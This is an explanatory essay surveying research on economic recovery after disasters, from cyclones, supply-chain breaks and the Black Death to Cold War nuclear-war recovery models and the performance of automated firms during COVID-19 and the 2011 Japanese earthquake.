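Economists disagree about whether disasters have lasting effects on national economies. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, describe four possibilities. Rebuilding might stimulate the economy and make it richer, or modern replacements for old equipment might make it richer after an initial setback. The economy might return to its old trend, as the Solow model predicts. Or it might grow at its usual rate from a lower starting point and never catch up.

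Hsiang and Jina tested these possibilities with tropical cyclones, because nobody can predict years ahead which country a storm will hit. They reconstructed the winds of 6,712 storms between 1950 and 2008 and calculated each country's average exposure in each year. They then compared each country's growth in the years after a storm with its growth at other times, adjusting for the country's own trend and for anything that affected the whole world that year.

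In the storm data, income per head did not recover within 20 years. Two decades after a storm year worse than 90% of those in the data, it was 7.4% lower than it would have been otherwise, about the same loss as after a banking crisis. After the worst 1% of storm years, the loss was 14.9%. Growth was slightly lower in each of the 15 years after the storm. In the 7.4% case the difference was around half a percentage point a year, too small to notice in the national accounts. The pattern was the same in rich and poor countries.

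One explanation Hsiang and Jina discuss is that families spend money on replacing their homes instead of on productive investment. In the Solow model, a lower investment rate causes this same slow drift away from the old growth path.

Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used the synthetic method, as duPont and Noy later did for Kobe, but compared countries instead of prefectures, and ranked disasters by the share of the population killed. Ten disasters in the top 1%, those with more than 233 deaths per million people, were early enough to study, but only four had adequate data and a good synthetic match. Ten years after the disaster, output per head in those four countries had fallen by 10% on average. Without the disaster, it would have risen by about 18%, so the countries ended up nearly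 a quarter poorer than they would have been.

Two of the four disasters were the 1972 earthquake that wrecked Nicaragua's capital and a severe earthquake in Iran in 1978. Both countries had revolutions in 1979. Once Cavallo and colleagues allowed for the revolutions, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect for the 18 disasters in the next group down.

The choice of counterfactual accounts for some of the disagreement. Cavallo and colleagues compare each affected country with a set of other countries that matched its earlier growth, and they leave out disasters for which they can't find a match. Hsiang and Jina keep every country, but their results depend on estimating each country's trend correctly, since a small error in yearly growth would build up over 20 years.

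The number of events probably matters more. Setting aside Iran and Nicaragua leaves only two disasters, so a loss of 7% could easily go undetected, and finding "no significant effect" does not show that there was none. Hsiang and Jina have thousands of storms but few catastrophes on the scale of the Managua earthquake, so they have to assume that what they learn from smaller storms also applies to catastrophes.

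Removing revolutions from the estimate is also debatable. Cavallo and colleagues could not establish that the earthquakes helped cause them. But if a disaster makes a government more likely to collapse, anyone asking how long a society takes to recover would want to count the effects of that collapse.

Older studies found that storm-prone countries grew faster, while newer ones found that storms reduced growth. To explain the conflict, Bakkensen and Barrage (2019), in *Climate Shocks, Cyclones, and Economic Growth*, re-ran both kinds of analysis on one dataset and found that both results held up. Comparing countries measures the effect of living with the risk, which may lead people to save more, while comparing one country's good and bad years measures the effect of being hit. In the version published in 2026, they estimate that climate-driven changes in cyclone risk will have a negative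 but mostly modest effect on growth, which can still add up to large welfare losses, especially in the Caribbean and the United States.

Even the larger losses that Hsiang and Jina estimate are far smaller than those in a global catastrophe. They also appear slowly, so treating the first two years as the whole recovery, as early accounts of Kobe did, can miss them.

### One missing part

A factory can also stop because of damage at a site its managers have never heard of. In March 2011, the earthquake and tsunami in north-eastern Japan stopped production at a chemical works in Onahama, the only one in the world that made Xirallic, a sparkling pigment for car paint. Within weeks, carmakers including Ford were limiting orders for certain blacks and reds across the Pacific. The works took about two months to restart.

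A customer who can't have a black car may accept a white one, so the pigment shortage reduced output only slightly. A missing brake part is more serious. Suppose an assembly plant builds 1,000 cars a day and keeps two days' stock of a valve that it buys from a single supplier. If the supplier's plant burns down, production continues for two days and then stops. The assembly plant still has seats, engines and workers, but it cannot sell a car without the valve. It therefore stops ordering seats and engines, and the firms that make them lose sales too. The damage has spread downstream from the valve supplier to its customer, and then upstream to the customer's other suppliers.

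Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of spread in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, using records of which Japanese firms bought from which. The worst-hit prefectures produced under 5% of Japan's output. In the year after the disaster, firms outside the area that had a supplier or customer in it had sales growth three to four percentage points lower than similar firms that had neither. Firms two links away also suffered measurably. The study used a model of the whole network to add up the effects, and estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's growth by 0.47 percentage points that year.

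*Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar, 2019) measures the effect of the same shock in the United States. It uses confidential US records of Japanese-owned factories there that relied heavily on parts from Japan. When the parts stopped arriving, the factories' output fell by almost the same proportion as their imports, even though they had lost no workers or machines. This implies an elasticity of substitution close to zero. The min rule, under which the scarcest input limits output, therefore describes real factories well for the first few months.

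*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) examined some 30 years of US natural disasters and the listed companies whose suppliers were hit. These companies' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points. The losses came mainly from suppliers of specific inputs, such as goods with no standard market or products that relied on a lot of research and patents. A customer that loses a supplier of plain steel bar can buy from another, but the supplier of a valve made to one carmaker's drawings may be the only firm with the right tooling, and the carmaker has to test any substitute before fitting it.

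Skilled people elsewhere can sometimes replace a destroyed plant's output quickly. In February 1997, a fire destroyed the plant that made nearly all of Toyota's brake-fluid valves, and most of Toyota's Japanese assembly lines were idle within days. *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1998) describes how more than 60 firms, few of which had ever made the valve, took the drawings and began producing it on whatever general-purpose machine tools they had. Toyota's output was close to normal again in a little over a week.

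The rescue was possible because machinists could make an unfamiliar part from a drawing, their machines were flexible enough, and the fire had burned only one plant. A highly automated supply chain would need machines that could improvise as the machinists did, so a line built to make one shape of valve in huge quantities would be no help. With the same drawings, a stock of suitable metal and robots that could change their own tooling, such a supply chain might respond faster than Toyota's suppliers did.

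### When people died and the tools remained

The Black Death is the closest historical case to losing half the workers and none of the capital. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, estimate that it killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352. England lost a larger share. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, estimate that its population fell from 4.8 million in 1348 to 2.6 million in 1351, then to about 2.1 million by 1400 as the plague returned.

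Output per head rose by about 40% between 1348 and 1400 on the same estimates. The Solow formula with an exponent of one third predicts a rise of 32% from the fall in population alone. The match is surprisingly close for an economy in which land mattered more than machines, and some of it must be luck. England's total output in 1400 was still about 40% lower than before the plague and did not regain its old level until the late sixteenth century.

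English wages rose quickly after the plague, and Parliament tried to hold them down with the Statute of Labourers in 1351. But prices rose too, so for roughly a generation most workers could buy little more than before. By the middle of the fifteenth century, a building labourer's daily pay bought about twice as much as it had before the plague.

Hirshleifer studied the Black Death for RAND in a second volume of *Disaster and Recovery* (1966), because planners feared that mass deaths might set off a cumulative collapse. He found severe disruption but no such collapse, and markets and governments were working again within a few years. This is encouraging, but few survivors of a modern pandemic could take over a dead technician's control system. Medieval villages could replace dead workers more easily because nearly everyone knew how to plough, and a neighbour could take over a dead man's strips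 of land the next season.

Population took far longer to recover than anything else. In *Pandemics, Places, and Populations* (2019), Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama found that European cities took about two centuries on average to regain their pre-plague size. Cities with good farmland nearby or good trade routes recovered sooner, largely because people moved to them. England as a whole took over 270 years, until about the 1620s. With steady growth of 1% a year, it would have recovered in about 60 years, but the plague kept returning for centuries.

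After the plague, English landowners saved labour by turning ploughland over to sheep, which need far fewer workers. The Mississippi flood of 1927 is a clearer case because the flooded counties of the American South can be compared with neighbouring ones. The flood drove many Black farm workers out of these counties, and large numbers never came back. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that landowners there then mechanised faster than landowners in similar counties that had stayed dry. This supports the idea that a shortage of workers can push an economy to automate, although these landowners bought their tractors from factories that the flood had not reached.

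The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed many people on every inhabited continent at almost the same time, and was far deadlier relative to population than COVID-19. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, estimated that it killed about 2% of the world's population and reduced output per head by about 6% in a typical country. They separated its effect from that of the First World War by comparing countries with different death rates from each. The fall in output was three times as large as the share of people who died, the reverse of what the Solow formula would predict. Illness, fear and closures probably caused much of this fall, which makes the first year or two of a pandemic worse than the death toll suggests.

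### Help from outside

Hirshleifer separated local disasters, in which the rest of the economy can help, from general ones, in which it can't. Nearly all the fast recoveries in this section followed local disasters. The destruction in the Kobe earthquake came to about 2.5% of Japan's yearly output. Japan was investing around 30% of its output each year, so about a month's investment could have paid for all of it. Hyogo, the prefecture that includes Kobe, had a little over 4% of Japan's people. If it had produced the same share of national output and had to rebuild alone, the work would have taken all its investment for nearly two years, leaving nothing to make up for ordinary wear. If every region of the world had suffered Hyogo's losses, each would have been in that position.

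Money is of little use unless someone has goods to sell. Kobe could import cranes, steel and cement because the plants that made them were still running, and its residents could find jobs in Osaka. Toyota could turn to dozens of undamaged workshops, and Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, where only Nagasaki had also been hit by an atomic bomb.

Generous aid can more than make up for the economic damage of a disaster. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed roughly 130,000 people in the Indonesian province of Aceh. According to *Bouncing Back Better?*, a tutorial based on a study by Heger and Neumayer (2019), donors and the Indonesian government then spent about $7 billion there, in the largest reconstruction effort the developing world had seen. Heger and Neumayer found that the flooded districts ended up producing more than they would have without the tsunami. Kobe's long decline shows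 that money doesn't guarantee this, even in a rich country.

A global shock would remove most of this help, but also some of the competition. Part of Kobe's lasting loss came from ships moving to undamaged ports. If the same earthquake had also closed Busan, the shipping lines might have come back to Kobe. A region that escaped a global shock would likewise have few rivals, whether its factories were automated or staffed by people.

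The recoveries with the least outside help were among the slowest. Europe had no outside help after the Black Death, and its population took centuries to recover. Germany after 1945 is closer to a general disaster in an industrial economy, since the war had exhausted nearly all its neighbours too. But even in the hungry winter of 1946–47, people in West German cities lived partly on grain from American farms, which had not been bombed.

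## Studies of economic recovery after nuclear war

Cold War planners in the United States had to consider a nuclear war that might leave nobody to send food or equipment. They had no earlier war of this kind to study, so they used models. Hill (1987) reviewed three decades of this work in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a report for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Most analysts assumed an attack, estimated which people and factories would survive, and calculated what the survivors could produce. They generally assumed that if 60% of the population survived, 60% of the workforce would be available.

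These studies relied mainly on input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. If every tonne of steel takes a fixed amount of coal, and steelmakers can get only half their usual coal, steel output falls by half even if every steelworks survives. Models built on these tables in effect apply the min rule to a whole economy. Most of them leave out banks, police and the effect of fear on workers.

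In 1958, Paul Clark at RAND made one of the earliest estimates of economic recovery after a nuclear attack. He assumed that the attack completely destroyed the 50 largest American metropolitan areas, which had a third of the population and over half of manufacturing capacity. He estimated that the rest of the country could produce 56% of pre-war output in the first year after the attack. After ten years, output would reach 89% of the pre-war level if investment stayed constant, or 128% if the survivors held their consumption flat for the first five years and built more capital instead.

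The results depended heavily on how strictly analysts applied the table. In 1965, Wright and Smith simulated an attack that left 82% of industrial capacity standing. When they required every factory to have all its usual inputs, the economy produced nothing. After they dropped the inputs they thought factories could manage without, 78% of the surviving capacity could operate. In the same year, Peskin found that running the surviving factories on extra shifts roughly doubled output per head.

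Most early studies reached hopeful conclusions. In 1968, Bickley, Crane and Pearsall estimated that even after an attack that killed 90 million people, the survivors could live about as well as Americans had in the late 1950s, provided that someone first overcame the chaos and reorganised the economy.

### Winter's viability race

The economist Sidney Winter asked under what conditions a damaged economy could keep going at all. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, made no forecast of what would happen after a war, and so gave no recovery time. As Hill explains, Winter called an economy viable if it could do three things without outside help: supply its workers well enough to keep them productive and willing to work, meet fixed claims such as defence or care of the disabled, and maintain its stock of capital. The smallest capital stock that allows all this, K*, is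 the solution of

L × f(K*/L) = cL + dK* + R

Here L is the number of surviving workers, and f is output per worker, which rises with capital per worker at a diminishing rate. Each worker's household consumes c, a fraction d of the capital wears out each period, and R is the fixed claims. An economy with more capital than K* has a surplus to invest and can grow. With exactly K* it stagnates, and with less it shrinks unless it has stockpiles to live on.

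Stocks give an economy time to rebuild. Winter described the problem as "a race between the reconstruction of the capital stock" and the depletion of inventories. Suppose an economy needs 60 units of output a month: 45 for its workers, 10 to replace worn-out machines and 5 for fixed claims. Its surviving factories make only 40. Rebuilding takes another 10 units a month, and each month of rebuilding raises monthly output by 2. The economy draws 30 units from its stocks in the first month, 28 in the second, and so on. It reaches an output of 60 after ten months, having used 210 units of stocks.

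If the warehouses held only 150 units, they would be empty after six months, with output at 52. People would then have to eat less or let machines wear out, and either would reduce output further. If the same economy could rebuild twice as fast, it would reach 60 in five months, well before its stocks ran out, and use only 110 units of them.

The example treats all goods as interchangeable, as Winter's equation does. Winter warned that this would make the results too optimistic, because the surviving goods and factories would not be the ones people most needed. For example, a country could have plenty of paint but no diesel.

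### The optimistic reading of history

In earlier histories for RAND, Jack Hirshleifer found that Hamburg recovered quickly and that no cumulative collapse followed the Black Death. His *Economic Recovery* (1965) applied these findings to nuclear war. He expected a period of privation but concluded that history "does not justify pessimism" about eventual recovery.

Hirshleifer had sounded less confident ten years earlier. In *Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (1955), he warned that the social and political effects of very heavy bombing might outweigh the material ones, because useful resources could lie idle or go to the wrong uses. The two positions are compatible, since a society can eventually recover from a long period of disorder. But the historical cases are weakest as evidence about the effects of such disorder, because Hamburg still had a functioning German state around it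 in 1943, and medieval villages did not depend on banks or refineries.

### Missing fuel and missing organisation

*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, relies more on reasoning than on a formal model. Of the several attacks it covers, the one on oil refineries comes closest to a pure bottleneck. In that scenario, the United States keeps about a third of its refining capacity and loses most of its ability to import oil, but most workers and equipment in other industries survive unharmed.

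Many kinds of factory can make up for lost plants by working longer hours, but refineries already run at close to full capacity, and OTA estimated that a typical one could raise its output by only 4%. The shortage would therefore last until companies had built new refineries and ports. OTA said this would take "years" but didn't give a number. The attack would also have killed many of the people who knew how to build and run refineries.

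In the meantime the government would ration fuel, giving priority to the armed forces, farms, railways and emergency services. Car and aircraft makers and suburban shopping centres that people reach by car would lose most of their customers. OTA compared the resulting combination of unemployed workers and unusable factories to the United States between 1929 and 1933, but still expected the economy to recover eventually.

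For a large attack on American cities and industry, OTA described the loss of a hundred million people but gave no figure for surviving capacity or recovery time. It thought enough equipment would probably survive, and that even a few million people could sustain a fairly modern economy under good conditions. Stocks would last longer at first because fewer people would be using them, although medicines would be scarce.

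OTA ranked organisation as the more serious problem because people specialise only if they can rely on others. A machinist will not leave home for work if looters may rob the house. The employer also has to pay in something that shops will accept, and lorries need safe roads to deliver steel. Ideally the government would survey everything that had survived, but owners would hide their stocks for fear of confiscation. Few people would repair a factory whose ownership was in dispute.

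Like Winter, OTA thought recovery depended on restoring production before stocks ran out. If production did not recover in time, it thought the country might decline to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages before stabilizing.

The outcome depended on the target as well as the size of the attack. OTA expected both the American and Soviet economies to remain viable after an attack on military bases alone. It was unsure whether the Soviet economy would remain viable after a large attack on industry, but thought that rationing and internal passports would help the government restart production. Much would then depend on the undamaged areas, which would have to take in evacuees while producing as much as possible.

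### When modelled economies collapse

FEMA and its predecessor also paid for new studies in the late 1970s. Greene, Stokley and Christian (1979), in *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, reviewed the research and held more than forty interviews with scientists and officials. They found no single factor that would rule out recovery, but also no way to prove that the country would recover. Like OTA, they thought the largest unanswered questions concerned management rather than physical resources.

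Greene and colleagues refused to define recovery. They pointed out that if it meant returning to prewar output per head, ten survivors living at that level would count as a recovery. Restoring the prewar population, economy and political system together would take several decades without massive immigration.

Another FEMA project, *Civil Preparedness and Post-Attack U.S. Economic Recovery* (1979), assessed existing models and found that most included little about communication, finance or government authority. Its second volume used system dynamics, a method that recalculates each quantity step by step from the others, so a small change can grow through feedback. The analysts Hill and Gardiner (a different Hill from the reviewer) built a model with only four parts: plant and equipment, intermediate products, labour and food.

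Over 24 simulated months, the same economy could recover or collapse, depending on how quickly information travelled, how long it took to find and retrain workers, and how much hunger reduced their productivity. Hill and Gardiner did not try to fit these quantities to data, so their model shows how an economy with enough factories could still fail, but not how likely that is.

Pugh-Roberts Associates' *Development of a dynamic model to evaluate economic recovery* (1980) describes a more detailed simulation, with thirteen sectors, that recalculates the economy at least every three weeks. It includes prices, wages, finance and the psychological reactions of workers, consumers and corporate planners. Hill explains that in this model a shortage of an essential input stops production, while a shortage of a less important one only reduces it. This puts the model between the min rule and the smooth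 formulas of growth theory.

When the modellers simulated the destruction of 10% of everything, output fell by 10% and then grew at its old rate. When they simulated 50% destruction, output halved and did not recover, and the economy settled at about a third of what its surviving resources could have produced. But when they repeated the 50% attack with public confidence held at its normal level, growth returned to its old rate after the initial fall. The collapse therefore came mainly from the assumption that workers would lose confidence and work less, which would reduce output and lower confidence further.

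The modellers placed the threshold for this spiral between 25% and 50% destruction, though they admitted it was hard to estimate. In Belzer and Roop's 1984 update of the model, the spiral began after a 30% attack.

Finance could also stop a recovery. In one run, the attack destroyed half the physical capital, killed a quarter of the population and injured another quarter, and confidence was held constant. Firms had lost half their assets but still owed all their debts. The economy grew for about three years and then declined. When the modellers had the government reduce debts in line with the losses, the economy kept growing. Pugh-Roberts Associates concluded that civil defence should aim for balance among sectors rather than save as much as possible, which makes sense if there is no fuel to run the extra steelworks.

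*Nuclear Crash* (Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, 1987), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a revised version of the same model to look for the smallest attack that would collapse the economy. The study left the psychological effects out of its main runs and concentrated on liquid fuel. In the model, an attack with 1% to 2% of the Soviet arsenal was enough to cause a collapse lasting decades. The smallest attack tested hit only commercial ports and the facilities for refining and storing liquid fuel.

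The mechanism is a feedback in energy, because companies need fuel to extract and transport more fuel and to rebuild the refineries that make it. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a refinery or power station usually takes ten years to build, and that a badly damaged coal-fired station takes five or six years to repair. They thought that most of the population might starve within months. OTA had considered a similar attack and expected a deep depression followed by recovery, but it assumed that a third of refining capacity would survive and that the government would ration its output effectively. If either assumption is wrong, the more pessimistic result of Sastry and colleagues becomes more plausible. They trusted the model for broad trends, but not for exact levels of output.

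### How far to trust the models

The most optimistic recovery times came from a 1973 study by Dresch and Baum at the Stanford Research Institute. Hill reports that output in the study returned to its pre-attack level within a decade even after the heavier attacks, while Sastry and colleagues report that it took up to fifteen years. Sastry and colleagues objected that this result was almost inevitable because Dresch and Baum had built steady recovery after the first two years into the model. For example, after a simulated attack on refineries, output fell to 22% of its pre-attack level in the second year, then jumped to 61% in the third. This happened because the model replaced lost capital after a fixed two-year delay, without accounting for whether builders could get diesel.

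Cochrane and Mileti (1986), in *The Consequences of Nuclear War*, objected that input–output tables describe an economy in balance, whereas a war would change what people wanted, what things cost and how factories made them. They also criticised most of the studies for ignoring social behaviour and assuming that institutions would still work. For example, the Federal Reserve had a bombproof backup computer, but it would have little to process if ordinary banks had lost their records. Cochrane had earlier built a model that allowed industries to replace machines with labour, and under some conditions the modelled economy never regained its old position.

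In a 1977 industry study, Block and colleagues found that a table with 367 sectors omitted some supplies that aluminium plants need, such as the heat-resistant brick for their furnaces. An input with no substitute can also be so cheap that it barely appears in the table.

The main reply is that fixed proportions can also make a model too pessimistic. Wright and Smith's modelled economy stopped even though it had kept 82% of its industrial capacity, and real managers would have improvised long before that point. Pearsall, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued that survivors could overcome most shortages by finding other suppliers, changing their methods or using more labour. Miller and Stratton later proposed a simple crude-oil unit that could make diesel long before anyone rebuilt a full refinery. Greene and colleagues expected most survivors to cooperate if they had food and a plan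 that made sense.

Cochrane and Mileti pointed out that the simulations that include feedback also use equations based on peacetime experience. Nobody has measured how much people work after losing half their country, and small changes in the amount assumed can turn a simulated recovery into a collapse.

| Study | People surviving | Capacity surviving | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, 1958 | About two thirds | 30–60%, depending on the sector | 89% or 128% of old output after ten years |
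| Winter, 1963 | No single figure | No single figure | None given |
| Bickley and colleagues, 1968, heavier attack | All but 90 million | 59–66% of capital | None given |
| Dresch and Baum, 1973 | Several cases | Several cases | Ten to fifteen years |
| OTA, refinery attack | Most workers | A third of refining, most other equipment | "Years" for fuel supply |
| OTA, large attack | All but about 100 million | No figure | None given |
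| Greene and colleagues, 1979 | Half | 30% undamaged, 20% damaged | None given for the economy |
| Pugh-Roberts Associates, 50% attack | Half | Half | No recovery in the simulation |

None of these recovery times can serve as a forecast. The short ones come from models that assume money, law and management still work, and the results in which the economy fails to recover depend on guesses about how badly these break down. Hill concluded in 1987 that nobody had produced a definitive quantitative estimate. The models are more useful for showing which shortages would stop an economy first.

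### If the knowledge is lost

All the Cold War studies assumed that some engineers, managers and farmers would survive. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez considered a deeper collapse in a draft written in 2019 and 2020. In her pessimistic case, society loses both industry and farming, and everyone who remembers how modern systems worked has died. Later generations would have to repeat the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

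Farming arose independently in several parts of the world after the climate stabilized, so Rodriguez expected it to return fairly readily. The industrial revolution has happened only once, which makes its timing very hard to estimate. She guessed that if history ran again many times, industry would appear on average about 10,000 years after farming, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years.

Rodriguez then considered what a collapsed society would inherit. It would have fewer easily accessible fossil fuels and ores, but it would also have books, scrap metal and engines to take apart. She estimated that these advantages would make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast as the first industrialisation. Applying this speed-up to her central estimate of 10,000 years gives a range of 100 to 3,700 years. She calls this range a "best-case guess" in her summary, even though it is based on her central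 estimate. Starting instead from 90,000 years, which assumes the industrial revolution was unusually lucky, gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

These ranges are mostly judgement, since we can't estimate how often industrial revolutions happen from a single case. When Rodriguez published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. By then, she also thought permanent stagnation was more likely than she had when writing it, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

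In Clark's Cold War estimate, survivors rebuild within about a decade because they start with working factories and people who know how to run them. Rodriguez's figures would apply only if that knowledge disappeared before anyone passed it on. Automated machines that kept running would preserve much of that knowledge in their software, but if they stopped, few survivors might have learned to do the work by hand.

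### Which of these obstacles automation would remove

Automation would most directly address the problems caused by sick, untrained or absent workers. Goen and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute estimated that, even where factories survived, a mismatch between available workers and jobs would cut manufacturing output by about 20%. Plants that needed no workers would avoid that loss and produce about a quarter more than plants that suffered it. This gain is useful but small compared with the differences that fuel and finance made in the simulations.

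The gain would be larger in an economy close to the threshold for collapse. Robots do not need retraining after each change of job, which would remove one of the delays in Hill and Gardiner's model. An automated factory would also not lose output because workers had lost faith in the future and stayed at home. In Belzer and Roop's simulations, output depended heavily on whether workers reacted to the attack by leaving their jobs or working less. But an automated factory that sells on a market would still need investors and customers, who could lose confidence.

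Automation would also leave some plants in better condition when people returned. McFadden and Bigelow found that a sudden shutdown is especially harmful to refineries, blast furnaces, coke ovens and aluminium smelters. An automated plant that still had power could shut down slowly and in an orderly way after its staff had fled.

Full automation would change Winter's equation itself. With no workers to supply, the term cL disappears. If each unit of capital produces q, as in the growth model for fully automated industry, the condition becomes

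qK* = dK* + R

When there are no fixed claims, any surviving stock of capital is viable as long as it produces more than it loses to wear. Food stocks would not limit the machines, but production of any parts they could not make would have to resume before stocks of those parts ran out. Surviving people would still need food production to recover before their food ran out. Feeding them would become one of the fixed claims in R, and whoever controlled the machines could choose whether to meet it.

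Fuel would remain a problem. In the OTA study, refineries were short of plant rather than labour, so robots could help only by rebuilding them faster, which would itself take fuel or electricity. This need for energy to restore energy production is the feedback that caused the collapse in *Nuclear Crash*.

Automation would also reduce some of the spare capacity behind the early studies' hopeful results. In Peskin's study, the economy roughly doubled its output because surviving workers could run idle machines at night. If a disaster destroyed half of FANUC's machining factories, the other half could not replace the lost output by adding a shift, because they already run through the night.

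Parts shortages could limit recovery more than they would have in the 1960s. In 1960, Bear and Clark studied 23 manufacturing industries and found that measuring and control instruments would be the scarcest product after an attack on the 80 largest cities, with demand nearly twice supply. In 1975, Van Horn and Crain worried that factories were replacing compressed-air controls with electronic ones, whose components came largely from two regions of the country. An automated plant needs far more of these controls than one with operators at every machine.

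In 1964, Dresch designed a master schedule for the whole post-war economy, using information from 509 regional institutions. By 1968 he had abandoned it as too unwieldy for the early months, when investment decisions could not wait. Modern computers could calculate such a schedule quickly, and networked machines could transmit data on their condition if the network still worked. But a central planner would still need to know what private owners had in their warehouses, and the owners would have the same reasons to hide it. Cold War economists disagreed about who should make economic decisions. According to Greene and colleagues, Winter expected that most decisions would have to be local because central control would be impossible, while Bernard Sobin thought that the government might need to nationalise much of the surviving economy.

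Security might even get worse at a factory with no staff. It couldn't lose workers who stay at home to guard their families, but nobody would be inside to notice a break-in. Survivors would value its copper cable, batteries and fuel, and removing a few metres of the right cable could stop the plant.

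## How automated plants and robot-using firms performed in real shocks

The Cold War models had to rely on assumptions about how factories would behave after a disaster, but some heavily automated plants and firms have since been through real shocks. COVID-19 kept people away from machines that still worked, while earthquakes, a fire and a power cut stopped chip plants even though nearly all their staff survived. These shocks were far milder than a nuclear war, and most of the pandemic studies measured sales or predicted risk rather than how long factories took to recover.

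### Robots and the risk of infection

Robots might help in a pandemic by keeping workers apart. Caselli, Fracasso and Traverso tested this idea across Italian industries in *Robots and Mitigation of the Risk of Covid-19 Contagion in the Workplace*. They measured risk with a score that INAIL, Italy's national institute for insurance against workplace accidents, developed in April 2020 to help the government decide which businesses could reopen. The score used a classification of 800 occupations to rate each industry by how much its workers' tasks exposed them to infection, how close together they worked, and how much their jobs brought people into groups.

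Industries with more robots tended to have lower infection-risk scores, even after Caselli and colleagues adjusted for other differences. But the scores are predictions based on job descriptions, and they don't measure actual infections or whether factories kept producing. The cause is also uncertain, because work that suits robots, such as welding heavy parts, may have kept people well apart before anyone installed a robot.

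In the first lockdown, the Italian government exempted only sectors it considered essential, so a factory outside those sectors had to close even if it had a low score. Car plants with many robots had to close, while food factories could stay open.

### Sales in the first year of COVID-19

Bisio, Cirillo and colleagues (2025), in *Technological adoption and Firm Resilience*, used official records of 20,620 Italian firms. They identified which firms had invested in robots and other digital technologies in 2016 and 2017, before the pandemic. They matched each robot user with a firm of similar size, age, region, industry, turnover and productivity that had adopted no such technology, then compared how far each group's results fell in 2020.

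Firms with robots lost about 8.8% of their turnover, compared with about 15% for the matched firms. In manufacturing alone, the gap was about five percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly one to nine points. Productivity, measured as value added per employee, fell by about 1% at firms with robots and about 30% at the matched firms. This productivity gap is hard to interpret because the statistical method gives enormous weight to firms whose value added turned negative that year.

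Many robot users also had cloud software, networked sensors or both, while the matched firms had none of the nine technologies in the comparison, so robots were not the only difference between the two groups. Firms that used robots but none of the other eight technologies did better on productivity, but robot users had a clear advantage in turnover only if they also used other technologies. Networked sensors and devices were associated with a larger benefit than robots, about 13 points of turnover. Monitoring machines from home may have helped firms as much as having machines that needed no operator.

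A deeper problem is that better-run firms automate first. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, which uses French data from 1994 to 2013, found that firms importing robots were larger and more productive than others in the same narrow industry, employed a higher share of managers and engineers, and bought the robots after a period of growth. Matching can remove differences in size or past turnover, but not unmeasured differences in management quality.

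Bisio and colleagues checked their method by treating 2016 as the year of the shock, and found no significant gap between adopters and other firms. This supports the method for ordinary years, but good managers may make the most difference in a crisis, which the check would not detect. The study also left out firms that closed before 2020, so it covers only businesses sound enough to survive until then.

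Evidence from poorer countries supports the same conclusion and has the same weakness. Calza and Lavopa, in *Digitalization and industrial resilience during the COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed a survey by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) of about 4,000 manufacturers in 26 developing countries. On average, yearly profits fell by 27% and monthly sales by 17%, and firms laid off about 16% of their workers. Firms with advanced digital production, meaning networked rather than isolated machines, tended to lose less than others in the same size class, and they made more changes to how they worked.

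In each of the three regions surveyed, fewer than one firm in six used such technology, and those that did were typically large and well connected to international supply chains. Calza and Lavopa adjusted for size, exports and other measured differences, but firms with rich foreign customers may have had help that the survey did not measure.

German manufacturers had more mixed results. Fraunhofer ISI's *How resilient were industrial companies in the Corona lockdown in Germany* reports on a survey of 237 companies in the winter of 2020. About 20% came through the spring lockdown without short-time work or severe supply problems, and another 19% were hit but recovered straight afterwards. The remaining 61% were still producing less at the end of the year than before the lockdown. Highly digital companies were hit more often than those with little digital technology but were also more likely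 to recover, and Fraunhofer ISI found no general benefit to resilience from digital technology.

A company's customers may have mattered more than its technology, though the results could also mean that complicated factories break down more easily and are quicker to fix. Electronics, engineering and car companies were among the worst hit, and they are probably also among the most digital. A car-parts supplier with a sensor on every machine still had to stop if the carmakers stopped ordering. Only 13% of suppliers recovered quickly, compared with 37% of companies making consumer goods.

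COVID-19 was a weak test of whether machines can run without people. Most absent workers were alive at home and could be reached by telephone, and technicians could return to repair a machine. The Italian government closed car, metal and furniture factories for several weeks, however automated they were. Bisio and colleagues' results held after they accounted for these closures, but a firm's turnover in 2020 still depended on demand. The Italian and UNIDO studies suggest that firms with more technology lost somewhat less in the first year, and robots probably account for only part of the difference.

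### Two thousand helpers at Naka

Chip plants are among the most automated factories in the world. Machines put thin discs of silicon, called wafers, through hundreds of steps in rooms with almost no dust, and in newer plants robots carry the wafers between machines. The Japanese firm Renesas has such a plant at Naka, north of Tokyo. It makes microcontrollers, tiny computers that typically cost about a dollar and control parts of a car.

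The earthquake of 11 March 2011 left the building mostly sound but wrecked the inside. A production expert who came to help told The Truth About Cars' *Inside The Industry* (2013) that the cleanrooms held jumbled equipment, pipes leaking concentrated acid, and dangerous high-voltage lines. Aftershocks came every two hours. According to the technology magazine CIO, even machines that looked intact could not simply be restarted, because the shaking had knocked them out of alignment and chip-making leaves no room for error. The plant also had to filter its air clean again.

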